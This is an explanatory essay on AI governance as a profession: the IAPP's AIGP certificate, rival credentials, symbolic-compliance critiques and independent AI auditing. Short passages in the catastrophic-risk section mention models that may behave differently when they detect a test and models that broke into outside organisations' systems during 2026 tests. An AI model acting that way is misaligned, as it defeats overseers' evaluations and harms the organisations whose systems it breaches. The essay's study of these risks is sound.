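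If everyone earned the median for their region and the certificate had no effect on pay, AIGP holders would average about $167,000 if 70% of them worked in North America and the rest in Europe. Uncertified people would average about $147,000 if only 45% of them worked in North America. Holders would then earn 13% more, half of the advertised premium, purely because of location. Seniority could account for more. The IAPP cautions that its results don't necessarily prove cause and effect, but adds that employees with more qualifications "tend to be more valuable", although the survey measured their pay rather than their value.

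The number of people trained is also uncertain. In the undated video *AI governance professionals*, Casovan, Brown and Ibeji mark the sale of the IAPP's 10,000th AIGP training. That is ten times what the founding supporters pledged, so demand clearly spread beyond them. But the figure counts courses sold, and an employer can buy places for staff who never sit the exam, while a candidate can pass without buying the course. The IAPP's total of 100,000 certifications covers all its credentials, and it doesn't seem to publish a current count of AIGP holders or a pass rate.

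### How conferences spread the idea

People who do AI governance in different departments may never meet a colleague with the same job. They can meet others who do this work at conferences, and AIGP holders can also count the hours towards renewing their certificate.

The IAPP held its first AI governance conference in Boston in November 2023. The IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional* lists the AI Governance Global conferences, training and certification among the main work of Casovan's Center. Casovan spoke in a session called "Auditing AI" at the 2025 North American event, according to the IAPP's *Ashley Casovan* page.

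By 2026 the IAPP was also building AI governance into its older events. It taught the two-day AIGP course in Washington in April and called its October conference in Seattle "Privacy. Security. Risk. + AI Governance". In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan, who attended for Ireland's inward investment agency, notes a move from principles to implementation. The discussions covered risk assessment, accountability, auditability and human oversight. Houlihan advises giving every use of AI a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence for its approval, which closely matches what the AIGP teaches.

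The Europe Congress in Brussels was more technical still. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan contrasts it with the previous year's general talks on the EU AI Act. One session covered what an assessor for EN 18286 would ask a company to show for each high-risk system. EN 18286, which covers quality management, is the first standard to appear for the Act's high-risk rules. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. An employer that only buys recruitment software doesn't have that duty, but its staff would learn from the session what to ask the vendor for.

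Casovan's panel on AI assurance included Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Anahita Valakche of Microsoft. They discussed standardised risk assessments and emerging rules for independent auditors, a subject that Casovan thinks would have drawn less interest a few months earlier. The IAPP held the congress alongside the Global Privacy Assembly, a meeting of data protection regulators, so people who write companies' AI records could meet officials who may later review them.

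### Rival certificates

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, is the IAPP's most direct competitor. Its AI certificates began as additions to qualifications that people already held. The two it introduced in 2025 initially had much stricter entry rules than the IAPP's.

| Certificate | Who could apply | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | Anyone | Foundations, law and frameworks, AI development, AI deployment |
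| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | Holders of ISACA's main audit certificate or an accepted equivalent | AI governance and risk, AI operations, auditing methods |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (ISACA) | Holders of one of two senior security certificates | AI governance, AI risk, technologies and controls |

ISACA's main audit certificate normally requires five years of relevant work, though education can replace some of it. An employer who sees the AI audit certificate on a CV therefore knows that the applicant has worked as an auditor or in a similar job. The AIGP does not show this, but it is open to the product managers, ethicists and policy staff whom Casovan's framework counts as part of the field. The AI audit certificate looks like the better signal for someone who will test a supplier's system, while the AIGP suits someone who has to get lawyers and engineers to agree on whether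 to buy it.

The two associations are moving closer together. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported in October that ISACA was adding a governance credential. Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current*, found at ISACA's Munich conference that security and governance staff were having to move faster just to keep up. Both associations can expect to sell these staff more training.

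Britain may produce another competitor. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, reported that Emma Logan of BCS, the chartered institute for IT, wants the AI industry to professionalise so that the public can trust the technology. BCS is also the government's partner in a group on AI assurance, as Computer Weekly reported in June in *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already considered how to raise the quality of outside assurance in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which Casovan used as a source for her framework. If the government backs a British standard for assurance staff, employers there may prefer it to an American association's certificate.

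### Whether certified staff prevent harm

No published study seems to have tested whether organisations whose staff hold the AIGP or ISACA's certificates have fewer AI incidents. The available endorsements are about hiring. In the 2025 report, Heather Domin, who runs responsible AI at the IT company HCLTech and holds the AIGP, recommends it as a way for applicants to stand out. That is useful to job seekers, but it doesn't show that the people hired will catch problems such as a biased model.

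A simple count of recorded incidents could even make the more careful employer look less safe. The hotel group's governance lead recorded an incident when the shortlisting rate for women fell in the fifth month. A similar hotel group with nobody in that job would have recorded nothing. A fair study would need outsiders to run the same tests on both groups' AI systems, ideally before and after one group trained its staff. It would also have to separate the effect of the certificate from that of a bigger budget, because an employer that pays for the exam may well pay for better testing too.

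## AI risk as a compliance task and the box-ticking objection

The IAPP trains people on the assumption that most AI harm comes from systems organisations already use, such as the hotel group's CV-screening tool. The law sets out those organisations' duties to the people affected, and managers carry them out by giving each system an owner, assessing it before launch and keeping records. The IAPP wants a trained workforce to keep AI in line with new laws and policies, but critics fear that these workers will mostly produce paperwork.

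### The case for compliance

Records matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a rejected applicant with a foreign degree sues the hotel group two years after the launch, and whoever approved the tool has left. Records let a judge see who approved it, which test results that person had read, and whether anyone knew that the tool marked down foreign degrees. Without them, the recruitment manager blames the vendor, and the vendor blames the group's settings. Staff also have a motive to think through their reasons if they know a judge may read them.

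The approach doesn't depend on unusual people. An analyst can run the monthly check on shortlisting rates without holding any opinion about superhuman AI. *Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) points out that aviation and pharmaceuticals earned public trust partly through routine independent testing. The paper is a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group.

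The focus on systems in use also fits the law in much of the world. Casovan finds that regions outside the US tend to put more weight on near-term risks, which the EU AI Act already covers. But this approach works only if the records describe what the system actually does to people.

### When paperwork replaces protection

Symbolic compliance means policies, offices and paperwork that signal obedience to a law without achieving its purpose. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced how it developed among American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but barely specified what employers had to do. They responded with visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm as the normal way to comply. Managers used these measures to keep the peace inside the firm,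 so they might treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash. Eventually judges began to accept the measures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had in effect helped to set the legal standard they had to meet.

Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to model how these offices and rules spread. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), which she wrote with colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often over time, frequently without asking whether they worked. This is good evidence that a symbol can gain legal weight, but it doesn't show that the typical equal opportunity office was useless, and Edelman accepted that some did real good.

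Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied her theory to privacy, the IAPP's original field. He interviewed engineers and other product staff for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), and drew on further interviews and internal company documents for *Industry Unbound* (2021). Many engineers thought of privacy as little more than encryption or a notice to users, and had seldom dealt with the privacy office while designing a product. Privacy staff, many of them sincere, turned broad legal duties into forms. Software vendors then sold tools that determined which questions were on the forms.

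The same conditions exist in AI governance, where phrases such as "human oversight" are vague and vendors already sell templates. In the survey for the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 61% named a lack of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance. Without such metrics, a company can count its completed assessments but can't tell whether they prevented harm.

The hotel group could easily end up doing this. Suppose the group writes on its assessment form that a recruiter reviews every rejection. At the pilot's rates, the tool would reject about 29,000 of 40,000 applicants a year. If two recruiters each spend an hour a week on reviews, they would have about 13 seconds for each rejection. Reviews that short would give applicants almost no protection, even though the statement on the form would be true.

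Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers in the US, Germany, France, Spain and the UK who were well regarded by their peers. The American and German officers had real influence over company practice. They had access to senior executives, placed staff in business units and got involved while products were still being designed. Privacy officers in France and Spain focused more on formal legal requirements.

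The book is most useful for its account of where that influence came from. The US Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, a standard so open-ended that no company could be sure of meeting it by filling in a form. State laws required companies to tell customers about data breaches, which made privacy failures a problem for the chief executive. German law protected the independence of data protection officers, who could also find allies in works councils, which represent employees.

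Bamberger and Mulligan chose well-regarded privacy officers and relied heavily on what those officers said about their own work, so their study shows more about what a strong privacy office can do than about what an average one does. Waldman talked to people further down the organisation. A policy that looks influential to executives may never reach those people, so the two accounts can both be right.

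Some of the conditions exist for AI. California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report certain incidents, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Penalties under the EU AI Act give executives a reason to listen to their governance leads. But a biased hiring tool produces nothing like a data breach letter, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. The EU AI Act creates no independent officer comparable to the GDPR's data protection officer. A company that buys its AI usually does so after the vendor has designed it, so its governance lead can influence the design only through the contract. An AIGP certificate confers no authority either. An employer that wants its governance lead to achieve what the best privacy officers did has to give that person the power to stop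 a launch.

Standards may not close the gap. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related work. Many criticised ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard, because it often covers only whether a process exists, not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could meet some criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount. Some interviewees would accept an imperfect standard as a start. Others feared that using a poor one even briefly would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance. Edelman's history supports the second group, because weak practices became harder to dislodge once judges had accepted them.

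### Systems that nobody should build

A thorough and honest assessment can still help a company do something it shouldn't do at all. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog made this point to a US Senate subcommittee three weeks before the IAPP launched its AI governance course. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, called audits, assessments and certifications "half-measures", which he considered necessary but dangerous if lawmakers rely on them alone, because they give the impression that somebody has dealt with the problem. He said the same of transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles and individual control over data. Citing Waldman's book, he argued that industry had routinely used such procedures to reduce data protection law to box-checking.

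Hartzog's main example is facial recognition. Lawmakers and companies responded with transparency, ethical principles, bias mitigation and consent, while firms large and small collected faces from the open web. Removing bias may make matters worse, because a system that recognises everyone equally well is more attractive to anyone who wants to track people. In his view, lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist. He wanted developers and deployers to owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people their systems affect. He also proposed licensing, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing.

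Much of this criticism should be directed at legislators, because compliance staff can enforce prohibitions but can't create them. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, with narrow exceptions, so a governance lead in Paris has to turn down a product that a colleague in a country without a ban could approve using the same form. Hartzog himself says that firm rules would strengthen audits and certifications, which somebody would have to carry out.

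His claim that half-measures delay better laws is harder to assess. The case of facial recognition fits it, but the EU adopted its bans and its paperwork duties in the same Act.

The IAPP treated the testimony respectfully. Zweifel-Keegan, the association's managing director in Washington, highlighted it among the events of a busy week in the column *A view from DC* and repeated the warning about guardrails. Members could claim continuing education credit for reading the column. But Zweifel-Keegan gave only ethical principles and transparency as examples of half-measures, leaving out the audits, assessments and certifications that the IAPP teaches or sells.

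The IAPP attaches a note to its opinion columns saying that it is "policy neutral" and wants members to hear a broad range of views. That is sensible for a body whose members include regulators and lawyers for AI companies, but it also makes the association unlikely to tell members that a lawful product is wrong. The IAPP does take a position on how people should show that they are fit to apply the rules. When the US government asked for comments on AI accountability, the IAPP called professional credentials an essential foundation for a trustworthy market, as Couch (2023) reported in *Notes from the IAPP, 11 Aug. 2023*.

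The IAPP rejects the charge of box-ticking. Joe Jones of the IAPP and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI open the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* by saying that AI governance "is not just a compliance exercise". Their reasons are mainly commercial. They write that governance gives companies the certainty to adopt AI, and helps them build products that customers trust and keep up with competitors. A governance lead with the sales director's support will probably get more done than one who can only cite a statute. But the business case is weak where harm costs the company nothing, as when rejected applicants never discover that a system was biased against them. Jones and Fuelle also describe the field's work as removing barriers to adoption, which seems to imply that a governance lead who advises against buying a system has failed.

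### Catastrophic risk and the buyer's view

Catastrophic risk means very large-scale harm from the most capable models, including loss of human control. It differs from "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, a category that can include a CV-screening tool that endangers no one's life. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon may never be put to a use in that category, such as sorting job applications.

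In her column of 2 December 2026, Casovan reported that her panel on AI assurance in Brussels had needed to separate catastrophic risk from high risk. The panel thought both deserved research and mitigation, but there was concern that fear of catastrophe could overshadow current problems with AI adoption. Casovan offers no evidence that this has happened, such as a regulator moving staff away from discrimination cases, but the worry is reasonable because legislators and auditors have limited time. A company could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that it has dealt with AI risk because it has a complete file on every high-risk system.

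A deployer's assessment can cover much of its own use of AI. If the hotel group wants an AI agent to handle bookings, it can decide which databases the agent may open, require a person to approve refunds above €200, and rehearse switching the agent off. But the group can't establish from its own tests whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or how well the developer protects the model from theft.

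The hotel group also does not see what happens before a model is released. The developer trains and tests the model, and may already use it to write code or help build the next one. In 2026, models from several developers broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. No customer's assessment would have applied to those tests.

Existing laws for frontier models also miss part of this stage. In *A view from DC* of 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois, like the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models, treat a model as a finished object to be reviewed at set points. They select models by the computing power used to build them, which is a poor guide to capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warned in November that public evidence could not rule out AI drastically accelerating AI research within a couple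 of years. People might then no longer understand the risks or react in time. A review just before release comes too late if the developer has already used the model to build its successor.

Newer proposals therefore cover the development process itself. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wants risk assessments during training and internal use, and evaluators placed inside AI companies. He also proposes mandatory tests by the government or licensed bodies, which could block a model. A further rule would set a speed limit of 60 to 90 days on using a new frontier model to improve its successors. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their research and how closely people oversee it.

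The hotel's governance lead can't do this work and arguably doesn't need to, just as an airline mechanic doesn't certify the design of the aircraft. Casovan writes that people who buy, use and govern AI help shape it alongside developers. The skills differ too. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating autonomous systems were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A single certificate would probably cover all of this badly.

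This division of labour is a good defence of the IAPP's syllabus, but it protects the public only if somebody competent does the developer's share of the work. Buyers can help by asking for the results of outside tests before they sign a contract. One hotel group has little leverage over a frontier developer, though a government or a large bank has more.

### Who checks the work

An outside auditor could expose a superficial assessment at a deployer or a hidden problem at a developer. Groves and colleagues distinguish three degrees of auditor independence. In first-party assurance, a company checks itself. In second-party assurance, it hires an outside checker, and in third-party assurance, the checker has no contract with the company. They cite the AIGP as an example of training for internal staff, so a holder who assesses their employer's systems is doing first-party work.

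*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes that governments mandate audits by professional auditors, under government oversight, much as they do for company accounts. The auditors would examine the data, the model and the way the company uses it. In the paper's hypothetical case, an insurer promises the fairest possible rates, but customers in some districts complain of high premiums. An auditor confirms the pattern by submitting test applications, then looks inside the system for the cause, which nobody could find without access to the data. The system relies on old data from a time when those districts had many young drivers and more accidents. The auditor proposes a remedy and later checks that the insurer has carried it out.

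New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and to publish the results. But Couch notes that the city doesn't approve the auditors, and that independence is the only qualification they need. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. A software trade body warned that companies might choose auditors by price.

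The law's measure is also narrow. It is an impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups, like the hotel group's 83%. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that this ignores accuracy. A tool that shortlisted applicants at random from a large pool would score close to 100%. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

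Later proposals focus more on the auditors. Writing about a proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act, Zweifel-Keegan asked whether someone should audit the auditors. The bill did not directly specify who would check them. It would have required separate evaluations from developers and deployers, with an independent auditor wherever harm was plausible. Developers would also have reviewed their customers' assessments each year, so a fault found by one employer could have led to a fix for all of them.

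California took up that problem in September 2026. One new law creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and another sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, StateScoop reported. Illinois had passed a law in July requiring large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit.

Britain has started with voluntary measures. Its AI Assurance Consortium plans to write a code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The non-profit Partnership on AI goes further and recommends regular competence checks, public registers of members and published disciplinary decisions. Such measures matter because a voluntary code has little force if members can break it without losing their standing.

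Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of certification or accreditation, though they disagreed about who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. They wanted teams that combine technical, legal and risk expertise, because few individuals have all three. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, from which an employer would learn more than from a single general certificate. They also warn that if experienced auditors see no need for a credential, it could come to mark its holders as beginners.

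The public may read too much into such labels. In a UK survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the government's roadmap, the national accreditation body has not accredited the existing British certifications for AI assurance.

Better-qualified auditors would still need better tests. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) describes a report from May that found limited evidence on how well current assurance methods work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remain very hard to build. A registered, independent auditor could therefore follow every rule and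 still approve a harmful system.
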